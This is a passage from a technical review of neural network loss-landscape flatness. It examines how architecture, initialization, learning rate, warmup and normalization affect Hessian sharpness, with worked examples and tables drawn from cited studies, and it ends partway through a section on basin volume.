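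The title overstates the result somewhat, because depth determines the size of the gap only when the task produces one. If the inputs and outputs have the same dimension and the target uses every direction, the group of small nonzero eigenvalues is empty. The gap is also too small to account for eigenvalues that differ by many orders of magnitude, since a seven-layer network would have a ratio of only 7.

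### Beyond linear networks

The ReLU conservation laws hold exactly under gradient flow, but unlike in the two-weight network, they do not determine the final sharpness. A ReLU network can fit the same examples with many different functions. Two solutions with the same imbalances may switch on different units for each example, and so have different curvatures. The proofs of the floor and of convergence to flat solutions also assume linear layers.

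Experiments show that some of the results for linear networks also hold for nonlinear ones. When Mulayoff and Michaeli trained their denoising networks from the identity, SGD reached flatter solutions and could use higher learning rates than with He initialization. They also compared six-layer ReLU networks trained with SGD and with Adam. The SGD solutions were about one sixth as sharp, and their signals grew more evenly from layer to layer, as the linear theory predicts for flat minima. But SGD used a high learning rate and Adam a low one, so the difference may not be due to the optimizer alone.

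Marion and Chizat repeated their experiment with GELU networks. When a linear rule generated the targets exactly, networks with small starting weights again ended with a sharpness below 2/η and close to the linear bounds. When they added noise to the targets, the sharpness reached 2/η at every learning rate and starting scale they reported. They suspect that fitting the noise made the networks sharper. If so, small starting weights are not enough to keep a nonlinear network flat when its training data is noisy.

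## Skip connections, normalization and width

The linear networks in the theory above are plain chains of layers. Most practical networks are much wider and add skip connections, which carry a signal around one or more layers, and normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Removing one of these components while keeping the training recipe fixed would test the architectural explanation directly, but a network that lacks a component often cannot train with the recipe designed for the full network.

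### Pictures of the loss surface

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) popularized such comparisons by plotting them in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They started from trained weights θ, chose two random directions d and e, and plotted L(θ + αd + βe) as a surface over α and β.

Loss plots that aren't adjusted for the size of the weights can mislead. Li and colleagues trained a VGG network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using batches of 128 and 8,192 images, and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked flatter without weight decay, but the large-batch solution looked flatter with it, even though the small-batch network still generalized better. Weight decay had shrunk the small-batch network's weights more, because small batches mean more updates per epoch. A change of fixed size is relatively larger for small weights, so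 the loss around them looks sharper.

Their remedy, filter normalization, rescales the random direction separately for each filter, which is the group of weights that feeds one unit or channel:

d_f ← d_f · ‖θ_f‖/‖d_f‖.

Each filter then moves in proportion to its length, much as each weight does in adaptive sharpness. The plots at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight network are therefore identical.

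Li and colleagues used this method to compare ResNets, image classifiers with skip connections, with copies that lacked them. At 20 layers, the loss surfaces looked similar. At 56 layers, the surface without skip connections was strongly non-convex, and at 110 layers it rose steeply in every plotted direction. With skip connections, the region where the loss stayed below 0.1 had almost the same shape at 20 and 110 layers.

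| Layers | Skip connections | Starting learning rate | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0.1 | 0.017 | 7.4% |
| 20 | no | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8.2% |
| 56 | yes | 0.1 | 0.004 | 5.9% |
| 56 | no | 0.1 | 0.192 | 13.3% |
| 56 | no | 0.01 | 0.024 | 10.8% |
| 110 | yes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 5.8% |
| 110 | no | 0.01 | 0.258 | 16.4% |

The deep networks differed in more than their skip connections. At 110 layers, the plain network started with a tenth of the learning rate of the network with skip connections and ended with 129 times its training loss. The plots are good evidence that deep plain networks are hard to train, but much weaker evidence that removing skip connections makes an equally good solution sharper.

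A two-dimensional slice also hides the sharpest directions. The curvature along a random direction is a weighted average of all the Hessian eigenvalues, so, like the trace, it is a poor guide to the largest one. For the same reason, a surface that looks convex may have many directions of negative curvature. To check for this, Li and colleagues computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues across their plots and found only slight negative curvature in the regions that looked convex.

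### How a skip connection changes the derivatives

*On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues, 2022) starts from the chain rule. The derivative of the output with respect to one layer's weights is that layer's derivative multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers, which are the matrices that describe how each layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. If several of these factors are small, the product is close to zero. A skip connection changes each Jacobian from J to I + J, where I is the identity matrix.

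For ten single weights of 0.1, the plain chain has an output of 10⁻¹⁰. With a skip connection around each weight, the output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59. Multiplying out the product gives

1 + 10(0.1) + 45(0.01) + 120(0.001) + …,

with one term for each of the 1,024 routes the signal can take. The route through all ten weights still contributes only 10⁻¹⁰, but the short routes carry the signal.

Skip connections therefore remove the plateau on which deep, narrow networks start, which makes the starting point less flat. If all ten weights are zero and the target is 2, the plain chain has a Hessian of zero, while the chain with skip connections has a sharpness of 1.

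In this example, skip connections shift the minima without changing their sharpness. If v is the weight inside a skip connection, 1 + v plays the same role as w in the plain chain, so the whole landscape shifts by 1 along each axis. This changes where training starts and the point toward which weight decay pulls. Real skip connections usually span several layers with a nonlinearity between them, so the equivalence fails. Still, a skip connection may lead to flatter solutions by changing which minimum training reaches, without making any minimum flatter.

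MacDonald and colleagues also argue that skip connections move the singular values of the Jacobians away from zero, which helps prevent the gradient from vanishing while the loss is still high. They used this idea to predict which changes to a ResNet would speed up training, and confirmed the predictions on four image datasets.

In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) measured the curvature of ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At every depth, removing the skip connections generally raised the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue slightly. On CIFAR-10, it also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points at 20 layers and 6.2 points at 56. The curvature results support a modest flattening effect from skip connections, but they chose the best learning rate separately for each network, so the training recipe was not completely fixed.

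### Normalization and the size of the weights

Batch normalization subtracts a unit's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalization does the same across the units for a single example. Either way, multiplying the weights just before the normalization by a positive number c leaves the result unchanged. If this holds for all the weights together, then

L(cw) = L(w).

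Differentiating this equation shows that multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c and the Hessian by c². Doubling the weights cuts the sharpness to a quarter without changing the network's function. Every layer can grow at once, unlike under the rescaling symmetry between ReLU layers, so raw sharpness can become arbitrarily small.

This complicates any comparison between networks with and without normalization. Yao and colleagues found that removing batch normalization from a 20-layer ResNet made it flatter, lowering the largest Hessian eigenvalue near the end of training from 150 to about 100. Removing it from a 32-layer ResNet had the opposite effect, raising the Hessian trace from 2,000 to about 10,000. These results contradict the common belief that batch normalization always smooths the landscape.

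These results do not show which solutions are flatter after accounting for the size of the weights. The networks also differed greatly in how well they fitted the task. Without batch normalization, accuracy fell from 92 to 87 percent at 20 layers and from 92 to 67 percent at 32, and the 56-layer network could not be trained.

### Normalization with weight decay

Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, use a measure that removes the size of the weights. Spherical sharpness is the largest Hessian eigenvalue after rescaling the weight vector to length 1:

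S = ‖w‖² · λ(w),

where λ(w) is the ordinary sharpness. They prove that full-batch gradient descent with weight decay tends to lower S in fully normalized networks.

Weight decay cannot simplify such a network by shrinking its weights, because their overall size has no effect on the output. But shrinking the weights makes each step turn the weight vector further, because the vector's direction changes with an effective learning rate of about η/‖w‖².

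Near a minimum the gradient is tiny, so weight decay dominates. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay strength of 0.0005, each step shortens the weights by 0.005 percent. After about 14,000 steps their length has halved and the ordinary sharpness has quadrupled. Eventually the sharpness reaches 2/η and the weights begin to oscillate, as they do at the edge of stability.

These swings push the weights toward flatter parts of the valley. If a swing has size h, two steps change the direction of the weight vector by approximately

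−4h² ∇ log S,

where the gradient is taken along the valley floor. Large swings also lengthen the weights, because the gradient is perpendicular to them. This lowers the effective learning rate, and the swings die down until weight decay starts the cycle again.

Under smoothness assumptions, and when the product of learning rate and weight decay is small enough, the weights follow a path along which S keeps falling. The speed is proportional to that product. At the settings above, the formula implies that S can fall by at most a factor of about 7.4 every 20,000 steps.

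Ordinary sharpness would not reveal this drift, because it stays near 2/η throughout. If S falls from 1,000 to 250 at a learning rate of 0.1, the length of the weight vector halves, from about 7.1 to 3.5, but the ordinary sharpness is 20 before and after.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on an 11-layer VGG network, modified so that multiplying all its weights by the same number had no effect. The network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1 percent. Over the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0 percent. Training then became unstable for a while, after which test accuracy reached 84.3 percent.

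Without weight decay, spherical sharpness hardly changed after the first few steps, and accuracy stopped at 66.4 percent. Without normalization, accuracy fell from 56.8 to 56.3 percent after the network had fitted the data. Spherical sharpness is meaningless for a network without normalization, so this comparison covers only generalization. That network also needed a lower learning rate after 7,000 steps to stay stable.

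The experiment supports the predicted drift, but most of the gain in accuracy came after the instability. The theorem covers small swings around a valley floor, so it does not explain that gain.

In smaller runs on 2,000 images, the researchers varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 10 and adjusted the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant. All the networks ended with nearly the same spherical sharpness, and their best test accuracies were between 52.7 and 54.6 percent. The learning rate made little difference because changing it this way in a fully normalized network is equivalent to changing the size of the starting weights.

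The drift also needs finite steps. For linear regression with batch normalization, gradient flow can end at any solution that fits the data, depending on where it starts. Gradient descent with weight decay follows a path to the flattest solution, however small its steps. In this model, the flattest solution is also the linear fit with the smallest coefficients, so the conflict between flatness and small norm that Matveev and colleagues found does not arise.

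This flatness therefore comes from both the architecture and the training procedure. The architecture makes the loss independent of the weights' size, and the training procedure then causes that size to drift.

### What width flattens

In the plots by Li and colleagues, 56-layer networks with two, four or eight times as many filters had wider, smoother basins and lower test error. Extra width prevented the chaotic surfaces even in networks without skip connections.

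Averaging over many paths can explain part of this. Suppose a linear network has one input, one output and n hidden units, and every weight is 1/√n. The output is then 1. If the target is also 1 and the loss is ½(1 − output)², the sharpness is 2 for every n. But in a random filter-normalized direction, the changes along different paths partly cancel, so a small step t raises the loss by only about t²/n on average. With 100 hidden units, the plot looks 100 times as flat as with one, although the sharpness is the same.

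*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) measured large eigenvalues directly. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and runs several attention heads in parallel, each of which gives every patch a weighted average of signals from the others. The average of the positive top eigenvalues fell roughly as the number of heads to the power −0.56, so doubling the heads cut it by about a third. Doubling the width of each head cut it by about 40 percent.

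So extra width can lower the largest eigenvalues as well as the average, but widening a plain ReLU network raises its sharpness at initialization.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Researchers disagree about whether transformers find flatter solutions than convolutional networks. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained a ResNet, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with ordinary layers that mix information between image patches. The paper reports each network's training loss after random changes to the weights.

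| Network | Method | Sharpness | Training loss | Loss after random changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | standard | 180 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5% |
| ViT | standard | 739 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% |
| Mixer | standard | 1,644 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4% |
| ResNet-152 | SAM | 42 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3% |
| ViT | SAM | 21 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% |
| Mixer | SAM | 23 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4% |

With standard training, the ViT was four times as sharp as the ResNet, and the Mixer was nine times as sharp. With SAM, both were flatter than the ResNet. SAM lowered the ViT's sharpness by a factor of 35, so the training method had a larger effect than the architecture.

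The training recipes differed in ways that could account for much of the ranking. The ResNet trained for 90 epochs with SGD, while the other two trained for 300 epochs with AdamW, and adaptive optimizers can settle in sharper regions. The SAM radius was also tuned separately, to 0.02 for the ResNet, 0.2 for the ViT and 0.6 for the Mixer, so the two networks that flattened most also had the largest radii.

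The size of the weights also affects these sharpness comparisons. When Chen and colleagues raised the ViT's weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5, the length of its weight vector fell from 340 to 212 and its sharpness rose from 507 to 2,252. Multiplying the sharpness by the squared length, as in spherical sharpness, reduces this 4.4-fold increase to 1.7-fold. The same correction reduces the gap between the Mixer and the ViT from 2.2-fold to 1.2-fold. The correction is only approximate, because these networks are not fully normalized.

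A better-controlled comparison changed only the ViT's attention, removing the softmax that makes the averaging weights positive and makes them sum to 1. This raised the sharpness from 739 to 1,236 and lowered accuracy from 74.6 to 70.5 percent. Architecture did affect sharpness here, but the result comes from a single pair of networks, and the version without softmax also reached a lower training loss.

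Park and Kim reached the opposite conclusion about ViTs and ResNets. They trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100, using AdamW and heavy data augmentation for both. The ViT's largest eigenvalues were significantly smaller in magnitude than the ResNet's, although more of them were negative. They attributed the smaller eigenvalues to the averaging that attention performs.

Using the same optimizer for both networks removes one serious confound, but the two studies also measured different quantities. Chen and colleagues estimated sharpness on a tenth of ImageNet's training images. Park and Kim computed eigenvalues on batches of 16 augmented images and included the weight decay penalty in the loss. The sharpness of the loss averaged over all batches cannot exceed the average sharpness of the individual batches, and it can be much lower if the loss is steep in different directions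 for different images. The two measures could therefore rank the same pair of networks differently.

Data augmentation made Chen and colleagues' ViT sharper in its steepest direction but flatter on average. Its sharpness rose from 739 to 1,659, while its loss after random changes to its weights fell from 6.66 to 1.23.

In both studies, the sharper architecture had the lower training loss, so some of the difference may reflect how closely each network fitted its data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because stronger weight decay raised both the ViT's sharpness and its training loss. The evidence does not support a general ranking of transformers and convolutional networks by sharpness.

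### Measurements on newer transformers

Measuring sharpness in large models takes a lot of compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that most existing studies use networks of about 10 million weights. For models with billions of weights, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness from the effect of perturbing the weights. The estimate closely followed the largest Hessian eigenvalue throughout the training of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million weights. This is encouraging, but Pythia-14m is far smaller than the models the method is meant for.

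Even with a good estimate of flatness, comparisons between transformers need a matched stopping point. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) measures the largest eigenvalue, the trace per weight and filter-normalized curves for several transformer designs, each at its lowest validation loss. Designs compared this way can still differ in training loss.

*Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) examined curvature within a single transformer block trained to classify MNIST digits. Both at initialization and after training, the largest Hessian entries belonged to the value weights, which produce the signals that attention averages. Training increased the Hessian's overall scale, but in this small network the architecture largely determined which weights had the most curvature.

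## Whether flatness at the start survives training

If a trained network's flatness comes from its architecture, its curvature at the end of training should depend on its curvature at the start. If flatness comes from the training procedure, networks that start with very different curvatures should end with similar ones when trained the same way. The answer may differ between the few largest Hessian eigenvalues and the many near-zero ones.

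### What happens to sharpness during training

In most of the networks Cohen and colleagues trained, low sharpness at the start did not last. The simplest case is their small network with two hidden layers, trained with a learning rate so low that sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. With squared loss, sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until training ended. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness fell late in training, as it usually does with this loss, but the part of the curvature that comes from the network's gradients kept rising.

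In the VGG networks and the ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10, sharpness at first rises along the same path whatever the learning rate. When sharpness is plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the curves coincide until each run reaches its own threshold, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.02 and 200 for 0.01. The shared path is that of gradient flow, so it depends on the network, the data and the starting weights. In these networks, the learning rate determines where sharpness stops rising but does not cause the rise. The transformer and the deep linear network did not follow this pattern.

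Cohen and colleagues also measured how far sharpness rises under gradient flow, using five random starts for each setting. The peak was higher in deeper networks (one to four hidden layers) and with larger training sets, and generally lower in wider networks (32 to 1,024 units per layer). In the width-scaled parameterization that theorists use, sharpness is predicted to stay constant during training as width goes to infinity, and the measured ratio of peak to initial sharpness did fall as width grew. Very wide networks therefore come closest to keeping their initial sharpness. These experiments used cross-entropy, however, and *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) found that the width trend may not hold for squared loss.

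Sharpness can also fall during training. In a network with batch normalization and squared loss, it started high, dropped as soon as training began, and never returned to its initial level. With SGD on batches of eight images and cross-entropy loss, it fell for most of training. This fall began when training accuracy was only 66 percent, too early for confident predictions to explain it.

### Why sharpness rises

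Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) suggests that a network must become more sensitive to its inputs to fit the training data. Deep networks initially give similar outputs for different inputs, and those outputs must move apart to fit different labels. The paper proves that sensitivity must rise from a low starting point under any training procedure that lowers the loss on every example. It only assumes that sensitivity is linked to the Hessian, and expects this link to be weak in very wide networks, which would explain why they sharpen less.

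*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that sharpness rises under specific conditions on the data. One condition is that the inputs vary at least twice as much along their main direction as along the next. Yoo and colleagues point out that the result covers only part of training and does not give the final sharpness.

Yoo and colleagues do predict the final value, using a linear network with a single unit in each hidden layer. Let Q be the squared length of the smallest coefficient vector with which a linear model fits every label. They call Q the difficulty of the dataset. If the D layers are balanced, each has a squared length of Q^(1/D). A change in the first layer reaches the output through the other D − 1 layers, whose squared product is Q^((D−1)/D). The predicted sharpness is therefore

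S = a · Q^((D−1)/D),

where a is the largest average square of the inputs along any direction. The other layers add little on the datasets they examined. The table gives average predictions for telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Difficulty Q | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 283 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,111 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 9,876 | 16,391 |

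For a two-layer network, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 images raises the predicted final sharpness 14-fold. The sharpness at initialization should barely change, because the bounds that Yoo and colleagues derive for it contain only averages over the dataset. The same network with the same starting weights can therefore end training at very different sharpness depending on the size of the training set. Depth raises the final sharpness only when Q is above 1.

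The formula also worked in wider networks that started from ordinary random weights. Yoo and colleagues trained each network on 50 random subsets of the data, using an approximation of gradient flow. Predicted and measured sharpness correlated at 0.99 in a five-layer linear network with 2,048 units per layer and at 0.81 in a four-layer tanh network with 1,024, though the absolute values did not match exactly. Because the formula uses no measurement of the starting weights, these correlations are good evidence that data and depth largely determine where gradient flow ends.

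The starting weights still affect the final sharpness because gradient flow conserves the imbalance between layers, but the effect is smaller on harder tasks. In the two-weight network with target y and imbalance C, the final sharpness is √(C² + 4y²). Raising C from 0 to 3 increases the sharpness from 2 to 3.6 when y is 1, but only from 20 to 20.2 when y is 10.

SGD weakens even this influence. Yoo and colleagues prove for two layers that batch noise adds to the change in imbalance at each step, by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. With 1,000 examples, cutting the batch from 100 to 10 makes the added change 11 times as large for the same weights. In their experiments, this added change moved the weights toward flatter solutions. The theorem covers only a single step, so it does not prove that SGD ends at a flatter solution. In *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative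 sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, Agarwala and Pennington (2024) also derive that the large eigenvalues rise more slowly under SGD. At small batch sizes, they find a separate stability limit that depends on the trace of the neural tangent kernel instead of the largest Hessian eigenvalues.

### The first steps at a high learning rate

A high learning rate can remove much of the initial curvature before progressive sharpening begins. Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with SGD and wrote the learning rate as c/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialization. The starting point is unstable when c is above 2. Sharpness typically changed quickly in the first few steps, stayed level for a while, rose, and finally hovered near the stability threshold.

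In seven-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the level of the early plateau hardly depended on the learning rate when c was below 2. It fell steeply as c rose from 2 to 8 and stayed low above 8.

How the loss changes in the meantime depends on depth and width. In a five-layer network with 512 channels, the loss rose before it fell when c was at least 2.82. Sharpness also rose at first when c was at least 5.65, and training diverged when c was above 17.14. In a ten-layer network with 128 channels, the loss did not rise at any step unless c was at least 36.75, about 18 times the stability threshold.

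The two-weight network shows how sharpness and loss can fall together above the threshold. With a target of 0, the output f is also the error, and each step changes s = w₁² + w₂² by

−ηf²(4 − ηs).

At the starting point (2, 1), the sharpness is 6.77, so the point is unstable for learning rates above 0.295. With the same start and architecture, training at a learning rate of 0.1 ends at a sharpness of about 2.82. At 0.4, the first step lowers the loss from 2 to 0.26, and training ends at a sharpness of about 0.97, just over a third of the sharpness reached at 0.1.

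In a wide network, the same formula has f²/width in place of f², so one step barely changes the curvature. The curvature drops only once f² is comparable to the width. Until then, the output overshoots by more with each step, so the loss rises first.

Kalra and Barkeshli set the last layer's weights to zero so that the network's output started at zero. The range of learning rates at which sharpness dropped steeply without a rise in loss then no longer widened in narrow networks. The effect therefore depends on large initial outputs as well as on the learning rate.

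### Learning-rate warmup

Most large models start training with warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. One explanation is that warmup produces the same effect in small steps. Each increase lowers the stability threshold, and a brief instability pushes the weights to a flatter region, where the learning rate can rise further. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* shows this pattern in a transformer with about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, leveled off at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate decayed.

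Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, give a somewhat different account, in which warmup keeps the learning rate low until sharpness has fallen. They trained language models of 93 and 170 million weights with a warmup of only 16 steps. The loss spiked or stalled around the end of warmup, and the spikes were higher at higher learning rates. In longer runs, the best warmup length was proportional to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range, but doubling the rate once more did not lengthen the best warmup.

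Zhou and colleagues tracked sharpness in runs whose learning rate peaked within 16 steps, so these results do not show whether sharpness would have fallen without the high learning rate. They also plotted eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, but their stability condition for AdamW uses the preconditioned Hessian.

In their measurements, the models' initial flatness disappeared after the first update. Sharpness was extremely low at initialization, jumped after that update, and then declined.

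### Measuring curvature in large models

Computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue takes repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, sometimes hundreds of them. Fast implementations of attention often lack the second derivatives that these products need. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* avoids both problems with critical sharpness,

λ_c = 2/η_c,

where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Finding η_c takes only forward passes, which compute the loss without any derivatives. The method tries a learning rate, doubles or halves it until the loss changes from falling to rising (or the reverse), and then repeatedly bisects the interval.

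For the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, the loss at the point (0.05, 1) is 0.525 and the gradient is (1, 1). A learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.43 and 0.2 raises it to 0.545, so η_c lies between them. Trying 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875 narrows the interval to 0.1875–0.2. After these five trials, the midpoint of that interval gives a critical sharpness of 10.3. In a real network, η_c changes little from one step to the next, so the previous estimate is a good first guess and five or six forward passes are usually enough.

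The exact value for this example is 10.5, the average of the two curvatures, because the gradient has equal components along both. For gradient descent on any quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient along each eigenvector. It cannot exceed the sharpness, which is 20 here, and the two are equal only when the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature, so they can behave differently during training. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, sharpness rose gradually from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the threshold.

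The method made it possible to track curvature in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly early in training, then rose for the rest of pre-training, which covered four trillion tokens (word fragments). It kept rising during a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective data.

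The measurements required two approximations. The batches were about 60 times smaller than those in training, which changes the threshold but should not hide a trend. The researchers did not have the optimizer's original running averages, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights held fixed.

This result extends the evidence for progressive sharpening to a realistic scale, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations. The learning rate fell after warmup, so the ceiling on sharpness rose the whole time critical sharpness was increasing. Critical sharpness may have increased because the learning rate fell, or it might have increased under a constant rate too. Testing this would require training a second model from the same starting point with a different learning rate schedule.

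Zhou and colleagues describe the early fall in sharpness in their models as contrary to progressive sharpening. The conflict is mostly about timing, because OLMo-2 and many of Kalra and Barkeshli's networks also became flatter early on and sharpened later.

### Wide basins and deep basins

Zhou and colleagues found that batch size affected both the loss and the shape of the landscape later in training. They trained the larger model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Runs with larger batches reached a lower loss, and those with smaller batches ended in wider basins.

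They explain this with the heat theory of gradient noise, extended to basins of unequal depth. In the long run, the probability of being in a basin is proportional to exp(−F/τ), with

F = L + (τ/2) ln det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom, H is the Hessian there, and the temperature τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose one basin is deeper by 0.01, but the product of its curvatures is 100 times as large. The deeper basin is more likely when τ is below about 0.0043, and the wider one when τ is above it. Temperature cancels out when two basins are equally deep, but not here.

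The loss curves fit the idea that the ratio of learning rate to batch size is what matters. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 gave almost identical curves.

The evidence on width is weaker. Every run had the same number of steps, so the largest batch processed 16 times as much data as the smallest. The researchers judged width from plots of the loss along a random direction, without adjusting for the size of the weights, so larger weights alone could make a basin look wider. The extended theory still does not apply to networks with exactly flat directions.

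### Static and dynamic forces

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, separate the effects of architecture and training on where the Hessian's large entries lie, which is a different property from flatness. They group the entries into blocks, one for each pair of units. In a network with one hidden layer, the large entries within each layer's part of the Hessian were mostly in blocks that pair a unit's own weights with each other. This pattern was present at initialization and remained throughout training. They attribute it to a "static force" from the architecture.

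With cross-entropy loss, the part of the Hessian that links the two layers started with a pattern of regular stripes, which faded during training. The paper attributes this change to a "dynamic force". It also proves that, at initialization, the blocks pairing different units shrink relative to the others as the number of classes C grows, in proportion to 1/C in the output layer and at least as fast as 1/√C in the hidden layer.

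*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar results for a four-layer network. The parts of the network's Hessian that linked distant layers were dense at initialization and faded during training, while the blocks within layers remained. Zhang traces the structure to the repeated multiplication of large weight matrices, an explanation close to the architectural explanation of flatness.

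But the Hessian's block structure does not determine how flat the loss is. The dense matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which is the Hessian of the two-weight network at (1, 1), has the same eigenvalues as the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, so the two are equally sharp. Multiplying either matrix by 100 makes it 100 times as sharp without changing its pattern. Dong and colleagues call structure and eigenvalues "rather orthogonal" topics. Their results show that some features of the Hessian survive training and others do not, but they do not show whether flatness survives.

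### The largest eigenvalues and the near-zero ones

Training usually overwrites the initial values of the largest eigenvalues. Sharpness rose more than 300-fold in the VGG network under gradient flow, and high learning rates lower sharpness within a few steps. In the linear model of Xu and colleagues, SGD with label noise ends at the same sharpness from any starting point. The main exceptions are very wide networks, whose curvature hardly changes, and training with small steps, which preserves the imbalance between layers.

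Under gradient flow, depth and data predict the final sharpness well even though the initial sharpness does not, so the final sharpness still depends on the architecture. A correlation between initial and final sharpness would not prove that networks retain their initial sharpness. In the theory of Yoo and colleagues, both values increase with the spread of the inputs, so they could be correlated across networks trained on different datasets even if no network retained its initial curvature.

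These studies track only the largest eigenvalues or an average, so they don't settle what happens to the near-zero ones. Wide networks have many near-zero eigenvalues at initialization, and trained networks do too. But in Lanzillotta and Hofmann's networks, the number of exactly free directions grew greatly during training. The total number of flat directions could also stay high while individual directions change from flat to steep and back.

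Testing whether training preserves the flat directions would require comparing the directions before and after training. In Arjevani's example, at least 89 percent of the eigenvalues are near zero at initialization. If the same share were near zero after training, two unrelated sets of flat directions would still overlap by about 89 percent, so only a larger overlap would be evidence that training preserves the original directions.

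### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would vary the starting weights, the architecture and the learning rate independently, on the same data. Rescaling the layers would give starting points that differ only in sharpness. Training would then run from each starting point at learning rates below and above the value at which gradient flow reaches the stability threshold. The two-weight network with a target of 1 allows a small version of this test for one architecture. Both starting points below have an output of 0.3.

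| Start | Initial sharpness | Final sharpness, learning rate 0.1 | Final sharpness, learning rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (3, 0.1) | 9.02 | 9.17 | 2.71 |

The starting point changes the final sharpness by 7.17 at the lower learning rate and by 0.71 at the higher one, so the effects of the starting point and the learning rate depend on each other. Marion and Chizat found the same interaction in ten-layer linear networks, where the learning rate mattered only when the starting weights were large.

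In a full-scale version, researchers should train all networks to the same loss value, preferably with squared loss, because cross-entropy curvature can drop late in training and distort the comparison. They should record sharpness, the Hessian trace, the share of eigenvalues below several cutoffs, and the overlap between the initial and final flat directions. If architecture determines the share of near-zero eigenvalues, that share should vary with depth and width but hardly at all with the learning rate η, even in networks whose sharpness follows 2/η.

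## Replacing the optimizer by random sampling

A more drastic way to separate the causes is to remove gradient descent. Researchers draw weights at random, keep only those that fit the training data, and compare the flatness or generalization of the resulting networks with that of trained ones. If the two groups are alike, the architecture and the data are enough to explain the result. Most of these experiments measure only generalization.

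### Small differences in width

The volume hypothesis relies on how quickly volume grows with the number of dimensions. A basin twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, which is about 10³⁰¹ times for 1,000 directions. With a million directions, a basin only 1 percent wider in each has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume.

As in the heat theory of gradient noise, the volume of a basin whose curvatures are all positive is proportional to (det H)^(−1/2), so it depends on every eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Multiplying the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, by 100 divides the volume by only 10, whereas lowering a million eigenvalues by 1 percent each multiplies the volume by about 10²¹⁸². Volume therefore depends mostly on the many small eigenvalues and very little on sharpness.

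The number of basins matters too, since many small ones can fill more space than a single large one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a large total volume. The paper distinguishes this from claims about the size of the basin around a particular minimum.

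### Basins of deliberately bad solutions

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared the basins of good solutions with those of deliberately bad ones. To produce the bad ones, they "poisoned" the loss to reward a network for classifying the training images correctly and a second set of images incorrectly. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained ResNet-18 and a poisoned one started from the same weights and both fitted all the training images, but the normal one reached a test accuracy of 97.1 percent and the poisoned one 28.2 percent.

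To estimate each basin's volume, they measured the distance r from the minimum to the edge of the basin in 3,000 random directions. The volume is

V = V₁ · average of r^N,

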